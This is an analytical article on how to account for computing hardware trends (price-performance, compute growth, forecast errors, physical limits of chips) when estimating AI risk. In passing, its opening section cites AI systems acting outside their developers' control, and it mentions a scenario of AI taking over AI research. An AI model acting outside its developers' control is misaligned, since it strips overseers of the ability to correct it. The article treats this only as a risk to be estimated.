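# How to account for future computing hardware when estimating AI risk

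## How hardware enters an estimate of AI risk

An estimate of AI risk combines judgements of how likely AI systems are to cause a given kind of harm and how severe that harm would be. The harm might be a pathogen that a novice makes with a language model's help, a large cyberattack, or a system that acts outside its developers' control. Estimating risk for a future year also requires an assumption about that year's computer chips, and leaving chips out amounts to assuming that they will stay as they are.

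A hardware forecast is not enough to estimate AI risk, because hardware affects risk through several steps. Hardware determines how much computation is available, how fast it runs and what it costs. Computation, together with algorithms and training data, determines what AI systems can do and how many can run at once. Whether those systems cause harm depends on who has access to them and on safeguards such as model refusals, data centre security, or a person who checks the system's actions.

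Hardware also differs from the other inputs in how it affects safety. Developers can change algorithms and data to make a system safer. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series from 2021, says that compute can vary only in quantity, and that more of it tends to produce more capable and potentially unsafe systems. This is slightly too simple, because defenders also need compute to test and monitor AI systems. But faster chips improve safeguards only if someone decides to use the extra speed for them.

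### Compute and its units

Compute is the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available. Nearly all of it now comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialized for doing many simple sums in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the inputs to AI. The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A fixed amount of compute takes less time on a faster machine. For example, Epoch AI calculates that the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus cluster.

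Training produces a model, and inference runs it. One training run takes far more compute than one use of the model, but a model can be used billions of times. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is an increase of about three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

A chip has logic units that do arithmetic, memory that holds data, and interconnect that carries data between them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travels between memory and the logic units. Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a real workload, and it falls when data arrives too slowly to keep the logic units busy.

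A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits each number has. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second, so analysts often compare chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules equal to peak operations per second times bit length. To add up different kinds of chips, they convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip released in 2022) with the same peak performance. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026.

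Price-performance and energy efficiency matter more for forecasting than the speed of any one chip. Price-performance is the peak computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule (FLOP/J), and it matters most where electricity is scarcer than money. A chip's price alone is a poor guide to either. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI.

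### The compute identity

These quantities fit together in a product:

training compute = spending × price-performance × utilization × useful chip time

Dollars times FLOP/s per dollar gives peak speed. Multiplying that by utilization gives the speed achieved, and multiplying the result by seconds of work gives FLOP. The 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a shorter version of this calculation from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which uses the cost of a FLOP, the money available for the largest training run, and algorithmic progress.

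The meaning of the last term, useful chip time, depends on how spending is measured. If spending is the whole price of the cluster, useful chip time is the length of the training run. But cost estimates are usually amortized, so a run that takes up a tenth of a cluster's working life is charged a tenth of the cluster's price. Useful chip time then has to mean the working life of the chips, because amortized spending already reflects the length of the run, and multiplying by that length would count it twice.

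Grok 4 gives a rough illustration. Based on the prices and specifications in Epoch AI's analysis of chip purchases, a dollar spent on H100s in 2025 bought about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If the chips work for four years (1.26 × 10⁸ seconds) at Cotra's assumed utilization of one third, each dollar yields about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $500 million and that about half of such spending goes on GPUs. That $250 million buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in training. The match is limited evidence because the cost estimate itself starts from the price of the cluster and the four years are a guess, but it does show that the factors are about the right size.

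### How much of the growth comes from hardware

Because the identity is a product, yearly growth factors multiply and their logarithms add, so the logarithms can be used to calculate each factor's share of the growth in training compute. The Epoch AI dashboard shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5× a year, training costs growing 3.5× and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49×. Multiplying the last two gives about 5.2, close to the 5× growth in compute.

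| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | OOM per year | Share of growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | since 2020 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Training cost | 3.5× | no start year given | 0.54 | 78% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Remainder: utilization and working life | 0.96× | – | −0.02 | −3% |

By this estimate, better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth and spending for most of the rest. This is a consistency check, not a measurement, because the series cover different years and different things. Training cost includes more than chips, while the price-performance figure averages the peak performance of all AI chips sold, weighted by spending. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the price-performance figure is 1.36× to 1.66×, and that range alone would put hardware's share between about 19% and 31%.

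The cost figure is the less certain of the two. An older series from Epoch AI shows spending on large training runs growing only 2.4× a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rate since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. If 2.4 replaces 3.5 in the identity, something else must supply a factor of about 2.1 each year, which is more than the measured improvement in chips can provide. The most likely explanation is that spending began to grow faster after the early years of the older series. Company accounts support the higher figure but don't confirm it, because their totals include inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page shows total compute spending growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

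A second way to divide the same growth does not use prices. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the hardware behind 63 frontier models published since 2018. The speed of each chip rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training 1.53×. Grunewald and Phenicie quote the resulting shares in *How AI Chips Are Made*: about 40% of the growth came from more chips, 33% from longer training and 27% from better chips. Utilization seems to have risen about 1.1× a year, but only 22 of the models had data on it, and Epoch left it out of the main split.

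The 27% here and the 25% above measure slightly different things. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much counts as progress in the second split but not in the first. In both splits, most of the growth came from using more chips for longer, which required more spending.

Hardware's share of growth in training compute is unlikely to stay at a quarter, because spending cannot grow 3.5× a year indefinitely. Cotra's model caps the budget for a single project at around 1% of the largest country's GDP. Training time is closer to its ceiling. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, after which developers would need to add chips faster to keep up the pace. If spending stopped growing altogether and chips kept improving at 1.49× a year, hardware would account for all the remaining growth,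 and an error in the hardware forecast would matter far more than it does today. Training compute would then grow about sevenfold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at 5× a year.

Better hardware may also have caused some of the growth that this split attributes to spending, because companies might not have spent so much on chips that had stopped improving.

### Adding algorithms

What a system can do depends on more than raw compute, so forecasters extend the identity by one step:

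effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability since some base year. If a new method reaches last year's result with a tenth of the compute, the gain since last year is ten. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

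The rate of algorithmic progress is poorly understood. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and cautions that the guess might change from day to day. Combined with 5× annual growth in training compute, this implies that effective compute grows about 50× a year, with a range of 10× to 250×. Better chips would then account for roughly a tenth of that growth on a log scale.

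Chips still matter, because the hardware and algorithmic factors in the product may not be independent. The same essay discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. If that pattern holds at large scale, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from having more compute, and a hardware slowdown would slow that progress too. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude or more. The result is a reason to avoid sampling the two factors independently in a simulation, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how strongly they are linked.

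### Four routes from hardware to risk

Improvements in hardware can affect AI risk in four ways. They can bring dangerous capabilities earlier, because a fixed budget buys enough compute to train a given system sooner. They can cause sudden jumps in capability if a new method arrives when there is already a lot of computing power available to run it (a hardware overhang). They can widen access, as falling costs let more people train or run a system of a given ability. They can also let a single developer or attacker run more copies of a system at once, and run each copy faster.

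Some routes depend on hardware more than others. Prices for users have fallen much faster than chips have improved. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. If the full 1.49× annual gain in chip price-performance reached users, it would explain between a sixth and a quarter of that fall on a log scale. Most of the widening of access must then have come from software and perhaps from competition between sellers.

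Hardware may increase the number of AI copies that can run by more than the usual figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in one year. Compute capacity as ordinarily counted grew 2.6×. The agentic inference figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which the ordinary count leaves out.

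### Better chips, more chips and different chips

Forecasts often use "more compute" to mean three different kinds of hardware change. Better chips of the same kind do more computation per dollar or per unit of energy. More chips increase total compute without increasing compute per dollar, and they require factories, memory and electricity as well as money. A different kind of chip changes which calculations can be done efficiently.

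Better chips and more chips usually arrive together, but sales figures can be used to separate their effects. Epoch AI reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs shipped through its partner Broadcom rose about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful on average, and most of the increase came from shipping more chips. The pattern was similar at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled the electrical power of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so computing per watt rose by about a third each year.

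Whether computing power grows through more spending or through better chips matters for risk because it affects who benefits. A company that buys twice as many chips of last year's design can train a larger model or run more copies, but this does not lower the cost for a small group with a fixed budget. A chip with twice the price-performance can help both, if the small group can get it. *Transformative AI and Compute* predicts that some of the benefit will come late. Buyers get better chips while designs are improving, and once designs settle, the same chips get cheaper because manufacturers can spread development costs over longer production runs.

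A different kind of chip can mean a new architecture on familiar silicon. Bitcoin miners moved to chips built for a single calculation, which are orders of magnitude more efficient at it than general processors but of little use for anything else. AI has no such single calculation, though its workloads could settle into one. A different kind of chip can also mean a new substrate, the physical means by which the machine calculates. Almost all present chips use CMOS, a type of silicon transistor, and the candidates to replace it include light and analog memory cells. The identity still holds for such machines if their work can be expressed in FLOP, but a trend line fitted to today's GPUs can't be used to predict when they will arrive or which AI workloads they would suit.

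## Carrying measured hardware trends forward

The simplest way to forecast hardware is to measure how fast it has been improving and assume that rate will continue. The argument for doing this is better than it may seem, even though every such trend eventually ends.

Computation per dollar rises for many reasons at once, including smaller transistors, denser packaging, faster memory, better factory yields and circuits specialized for the arithmetic that AI needs. Each of these improvements eventually runs out, and so far others have taken over. Their combined effect is steadier than any one of them, so a forecaster can extend the overall trend without guessing which improvement comes next. A forecast that adds up expected improvements will tend to predict too little progress, because it leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet. The main weakness of extending the trend is that past prices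 contain no information about physical limits.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for the broader claim that a technology's price falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the price is falling.

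Wright's law is older than Moore's law. In a 1936 study of aircraft, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of each unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. Under Wright's law, progress comes from production and slows if factories stop expanding, whereas under Moore's law it depends only on time.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much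 between technologies as between laws.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, then a constant percentage fall in cost with each doubling of production is also a constant percentage fall each year, and the laws can't be distinguished using price data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same similarity in 51 products and technologies. They concluded that Moore's law is just as good for forecasting business as usual, while Wright's law can help with policy questions if production causes costs to fall. Their tests of Wright's law used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

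For AI chips, the forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law could become very different. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If cumulative production also grows 2.5× a year while price-performance grows 1.49×, Wright's law implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of computation by about 26%. If buyers later ran short of money or electricity and cumulative production grew only 1.5× a year, price-performance would improve by about 19% a year under Wright's law and still by 49% under Moore's.

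These figures are only an illustration. Three years of data are too few to tell the two laws apart, and "computing power sold" already includes the improvement in chips that Wright's law should explain. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since cheaper computation leads people to buy more of it. But an estimate of AI risk under a spending crash or strict limits on chip production needs an assumption about how strongly progress depends on production, and shouldn't simply carry the 49% forward.

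### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the forecast starts from the new, lower price and does not assume a return to the old line. If the shocks in different years are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast is

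E[ℰ²] = K²(τ + τ²/m)

ℰ is the difference between the natural logarithms of the actual and forecast prices, and E[ ] means the average over many such forecasts. K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log price, which measures how far a typical year's change is from the average change. τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the drift.

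The τ inside the brackets represents future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m represents error in the estimated drift. Because the drift is a yearly rate, the effect of that error on the forecast grows in proportion to τ, and its square grows with τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the true drift.

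This version assumes that the forecaster knows K. When the forecaster must also estimate K from the data, Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which requires more than three past changes.

A test of the method on 53 technologies produced 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year made the formula fit well. Without that change, the formula will probably understate the uncertainty in a forecast.

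The test may also make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to remove. Even among the rest, they found some evidence that progress fell short of forecasts made more than 11 years ahead.

Computer hardware improves faster and more erratically than is typical in this dataset. The number of transistors a dollar buys grew about 65% a year, with a K of 0.24. For DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, growth was about 57% a year, with a K of 0.38. Based on 37 past changes, the formula gives a ten-year transistor forecast a typical error of a factor of 2.4 in either direction, which is accurate enough to be useful when the expected change is more than a hundredfold.

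### The measured trend for AI chips

The 49% a year comes from a series that Epoch AI built from chip sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch added up the Total Processing Performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 kinds of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Because it is weighted by spending, a very efficient chip that few people buy hardly changes the average.

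This weighting suits an estimate of AI risk because it reflects the hardware that developers get. It also makes the result depend on Nvidia's profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with an average of 1.4 × 10¹² for all chips sold at the end of 2025. However, Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what these companies pay their manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

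Growth within the series was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, grew to more than half of new spending. Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better than those bought in 2024, so neither year was close to 49%. In the last quarter of 2025 the average rose by only 2% or 3%, which could be the start of another flat stretch.

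With so few points, the estimated growth rate depends on the fitting method. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve quarters. Farmer and Lafond's random walk estimates the drift from only the first and last points, which gives about 40% a year on the same data. Over ten years, 40% compounds to a 29-fold improvement and 49% to a 54-fold one.

A longer comparison supports the higher rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, performs about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is also growth of about 49% a year. The comparison covers only two flagship chips, but it makes it less likely that the 49% is just an effect of Blackwell arriving near the end of a short series.

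The 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which compounds to a 22-fold to 159-fold improvement over ten years. This interval reflects only uncertainty about the past rate, whereas the error formula also includes future shocks. The table shows the formula's results for the 54-fold central forecast, with K = 0.24 borrowed from transistors and errors assumed to be normally distributed.

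| Basis of the ten-year range | Past years behind the trend (m) | Low end (90%) | High end (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the growth rate only | 3 | 22× | 159× |
| Error formula | 37 | 13× | 220× |
| Error formula | 9 | 9× | 330× |
| Error formula | 3 | 4× | 730× |

The right value of m depends on whether the AI chip trend is a new process that began around 2023 or continues an older one. Nine years, the span from the P100 to the GB300, seems a reasonable compromise. The hindcasts suggest doubling the squared error, which would widen the nine-year range to about 4-fold to 700-fold. K may also be too low. The two yearly changes in Epoch AI's series, 23% and 91%, imply a K of about 0.31, though two values are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

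Despite these wide ranges, extrapolating the trend works tolerably well over the next few years. With m = 9, the same formula gives a three-year forecast of 3.3-fold, with a 90% range of about 1.5-fold to 7-fold. Forecasts quickly become less reliable after that.

### Exponential or super-exponential growth

All of this assumes a constant growth rate. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rate has been rising for more than a century. It starts from a chart, used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil in a 2005 book, of calculations per second per $1,000 for machines going back to 1900. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would be a straight line, but the points bend upwards. The post's fitted curve had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which keeps shrinking. Extending the curve gave roughly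 a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, while an ordinary exponential gave about 10-fold.

The argument for the steeper curve is that short datasets capture only one type of machine. Each type improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and a trend fitted to recent GPUs would miss whatever replaces them. This argument has reasonable historical support. Farmer and Lafond cite long-term studies of computing that also found super-exponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less.

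However, the steeper curve has overestimated growth since 2023. Even if the doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years, price-performance would have risen nearly eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. In Epoch AI's series it rose about 2.5-fold, almost exactly the pace of a 10-fold gain over seven years. To reach a 1,000-fold gain by the end of 2030, price-performance would now have to more than triple every year.

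A defender of the super-exponential curve could object that Kurzweil's chart shows machines with especially good price-performance, so the average chip sold is a poor test. Google's TPU v6e comes close to the prediction, with about seven times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2023 price. But this ratio uses Google's production cost and Nvidia's selling price. Among Nvidia's own chips, the GB300 offers only about 2.8 times the performance per dollar that the H100 did in 2023.

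One of the post's readers, a former chip designer, made a stronger objection using Wikipedia's list of cheap computing systems. A 100-fold improvement took 6 years from 1997, then 9 years from 2003, then 11 years from 2012. If growth were super-exponential, these periods would have shortened. The last period implies growth of about 52% a year, close to the 49% that Epoch AI measured by a different method.

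The discussion also showed that individual points on such charts can be unreliable. The post credited Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card with about 83 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. A reader pointed out that the card's matrix circuits, the part that matters most for AI, can do 661 trillion, which moves that point by a factor of eight. The post's table also mixes 8-bit and 16-bit figures, which makes them hard to compare. Total Processing Performance corrects for precision, but this correction can't be applied consistently across a century-long chart. The post's author also described the fitted equation as an eyeballed match to Kurzweil's curve.

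For forecasts to about 2030, the constant exponential is clearly the better choice. The long record gives some reason to allow for a faster rate later, but a faster rate would require a successor to today's silicon chips to arrive on time.

### How past hardware forecasts turned out

Forecasts made before the recent chips went on sale offer another test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. One question was about the lowest price of a gigaFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor at the end of 2024.

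In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 into 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% interval from about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's estimate of what a dollar already bought by 2023 was above that range. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the question, but they were forecasting barely two years ahead, so a long horizon doesn't explain the gap.

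The forecasts fell below the current trend partly because some forecasters used outdated prices, and so unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in 2024 than it already did in 2022. Others believed that progress had slowed since 2010 or was approaching physical limits. The answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that prices would halve every 4.1 years, which is about 18% more computation per dollar each year. Over a decade that would give a 5-fold improvement, a tenth of what the current trend gives.

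Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show the same problem with starting points. In her 2020 report, she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. Between 2020 and 2022, her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 rose almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Hadshar explains that Cotra had based the first figure on an older Nvidia chip, rental prices that large companies don't pay, and lower utilization than developers were by then achieving. None of these corrections concerned the growth rate. A tenfold error in the starting level equals almost six years of progress at 49% a year, so checking current prices can improve a forecast more than refining the growth rate.

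Cotra also had to choose which past trend to extend. Hadshar reports that she thought the slower growth from 2008 to 2018 was probably more informative than older data, but that the faster earlier trend had lasted longer and continued through several changes of hardware. She compromised on a halving time of 2.5 years, which is still longer than the 1.7-year doubling time for price-performance measured since 2023.

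Many of the forecasters behind these misses weren't really extrapolating, so the misses don't count much against extrapolation. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had known answers. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their answers improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over trend extrapolation. These results are only indirect evidence about chips, because the questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture and many involved quantities that change slowly, which makes extrapolation look good.

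A more direct test comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. Its hardware projections come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), and its estimates of how many AI copies could run, and how fast, depend on them. Dean split the growth of the world's AI computing power into two factors, chip efficiency and chip production. He expected efficiency, measured as performance per unit of chip area, to improve 1.35× a year, continuing an older trend from Epoch AI. He expected production to grow 1.65× a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Capacity in both would double each year, but he divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Multiplying the two factors gives about 2.25× a year.

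The result was 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending and performance per dollar convert to the same unit at a price of $26,000 per H100.

| H100-equivalents (millions) | Dean's estimate or forecast | Implied by Epoch AI's sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or sold in 2023 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Produced or sold in 2024 | 5 | 5.0 |
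| Produced or sold in 2025 | 11 | 15.7 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 | 22 (sold since 2023) |

Dean's starting point for 2024 was accurate, but his forecast for 2025 was about 30% too low. The gap in the totals is probably larger than it looks, because the 22 million excludes everything sold before 2023. Some of the difference may arise because Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, and some were not yet running at the end of the year.

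Most of the surprise seems to have come from cheaper computation. Spending on AI chips rose about 63% from 2024 to 2025 in Epoch AI's data, while performance per dollar rose 91%. Dean had expected the full cost of owning an H100-equivalent to fall from $40,000 to $25,000, which is a 60% gain in performance per dollar. The comparison is loose because ownership costs include buildings and electricity. The sales data also omit chip area, so the 1.35× can't be checked directly against them. But a smooth yearly rate was likely to be wrong for a year when one chip generation replaced another.

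Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 also looks too low. Sales were about 5.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If they stayed at that quarterly level throughout 2026, the total sold since 2023 would reach about 43 million by the end of the year. If they grew at the recent rate of 2.5× a year, the total would reach about 61 million, about 50% above the forecast.

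## The case that chips are nearing physical limits

Extending the measured trend assumes that new sources of improvement will keep replacing old ones. The case against this assumption is that the largest recent sources are finite. A number can't be represented with fewer than one bit, a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. If the old sources run out before engineers find equally good replacements, a forecast of 49% improvement a year will be too high.

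### Where the recent gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the growth in Nvidia's chip speed by cause. His slides, hosted by the National Academies, show single-chip inference speed rising about 5,000-fold in 12 years, from the K20X to the B200. The gains from each cause multiply, so the shares below are calculated with logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth | Room left |
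|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32× | 41% | Two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 30% | Only the overhead that remains |
| Manufacturing process | about 3× | 13% | Some, at rising cost |
| Sparsity | 2× | 8% | Depends on how many zeros a model can tolerate |
| Larger dies | 2× | 8% | None for a single die |

The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so shorter numbers let designers fit many more multipliers on a chip. Complex instructions help because one command now multiplies whole blocks of numbers, which spreads the overhead of fetching and decoding it over many operations. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero when a model's zeros follow a set pattern.

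Dally's earlier version of the same breakdown, in *NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023), ended with the H100 and a 1,000-fold gain. Almost all of the fivefold difference between the two versions comes from 4-bit numbers and doubling the silicon in each chip. Both steps would be hard to repeat. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, each of which gave a gain of about 3.2×. Two more would give about 10×, but only if models still worked with one-bit numbers.

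The 49% trend depends less on shorter numbers than Dally's figures do, because Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies speed by bit length. Moving from 32 bits to 4 gave 32 times as many operations but only 4 times the TPP. TPP can still overstate a chip's performance on work that needs longer numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, Rubin, its flagship chip for 2026, has about nine times the TPP of an H100 but only four times its speed at 16 bits.

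The contribution from manufacturing looks small for a period in which the industry went from "28 nm" to "4 nm" technology. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, finds a similarly modest effect by a different method, modeling one chip design made with successive technologies. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up large language models by at most 2.9×, compared with the 8× that three generations would traditionally bring. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives 1.45×. The model assumes that smaller transistors speed up arithmetic about 14.5× but leave memory bandwidth unchanged. Since memory bandwidth limits about a quarter of the running time, even infinitely fast arithmetic would give a speedup of less than 4×. Real chip generations also add bandwidth, so these figures show the effect of transistors alone and don't predict how much faster the next chip will be.

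Smaller transistors are also no longer much cheaper. In the same article, a transistor costs 0.52 times as much at 5 nm as at 12 nm, and 0.50 times as much at 3 nm. The small drop from 5 nm to 3 nm is uncertain, because the article's own figures for wafer price and chip area imply a drop of about a fifth.

Dies have almost stopped growing. The H100's die covers 814 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Blackwell and Rubin avoid this limit by joining two large dies in one package, which makes each chip faster but does little for price-performance, since the buyer pays for twice the silicon. Stacking dies vertically would shorten the wires between them, but John Hennessy's 2026 Stanford lecture slides list cooling, the density of connections between layers, and reliability and yield as obstacles.

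### The 2022 model of GPU limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* turned the limits on transistor size into a forecast in 2022. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, it found that two features explained about 95% of the variation in speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size)

Epoch extended past trends in process size (the label in nanometres that manufacturers give each technology) and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) until each reached a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking probably somewhere between 3 nm and 0.7 nm, which is slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors for each one, and in the model, this stops near the lowest number of transistors per core found in past chips. The median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033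 for the second. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in single precision (32-bit numbers).

Nvidia lists Rubin at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in single precision, which is already within that range, although each of its two dies reaches only half that speed. But the model leaves out tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that now do most of the computation in AI. Rubin's tensor cores reach 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ at 4 bits. A plateau in ordinary single-precision speed would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau in computing speed for AI.

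Process size is also a weak basis for estimating a physical limit, because it has become mostly a marketing label. Neighbouring transistor gates on a "3 nm" chip are about 48 nm apart. Epoch acknowledged this problem but still used process size because it had closely tracked real dimensions in the past.

Epoch converts the model's plateau into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, a figure that needs correcting before anyone uses it in a cost estimate. That range is actually the total FLOP one GPU would perform in three years. Dividing it by a price of $10,000 would give 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

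### The energy ceiling for silicon chips

A limit on energy efficiency is more useful than a limit on the speed of one chip, because it also applies to a data centre full of chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit by adding up the energy that one 4-bit operation must use:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy lost when transistors switch, and the second is the energy needed to charge the wires between them.

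| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, heat lost per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Thermodynamic minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with control circuits |
| C, capacitance of the wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | Today's value, and a tenfold improvement on it |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
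| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

Chips also lose energy through leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off. Ho and colleagues found this loss negligible in most cases, because the fin-shaped transistors adopted in the 2010s leak far less than earlier designs.

They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to get a distribution for the ceiling. Its geometric mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Their printed range for the wires alone seems to omit the square on the voltage. A rough recalculation with V² gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the error doesn't appear to affect the main result.

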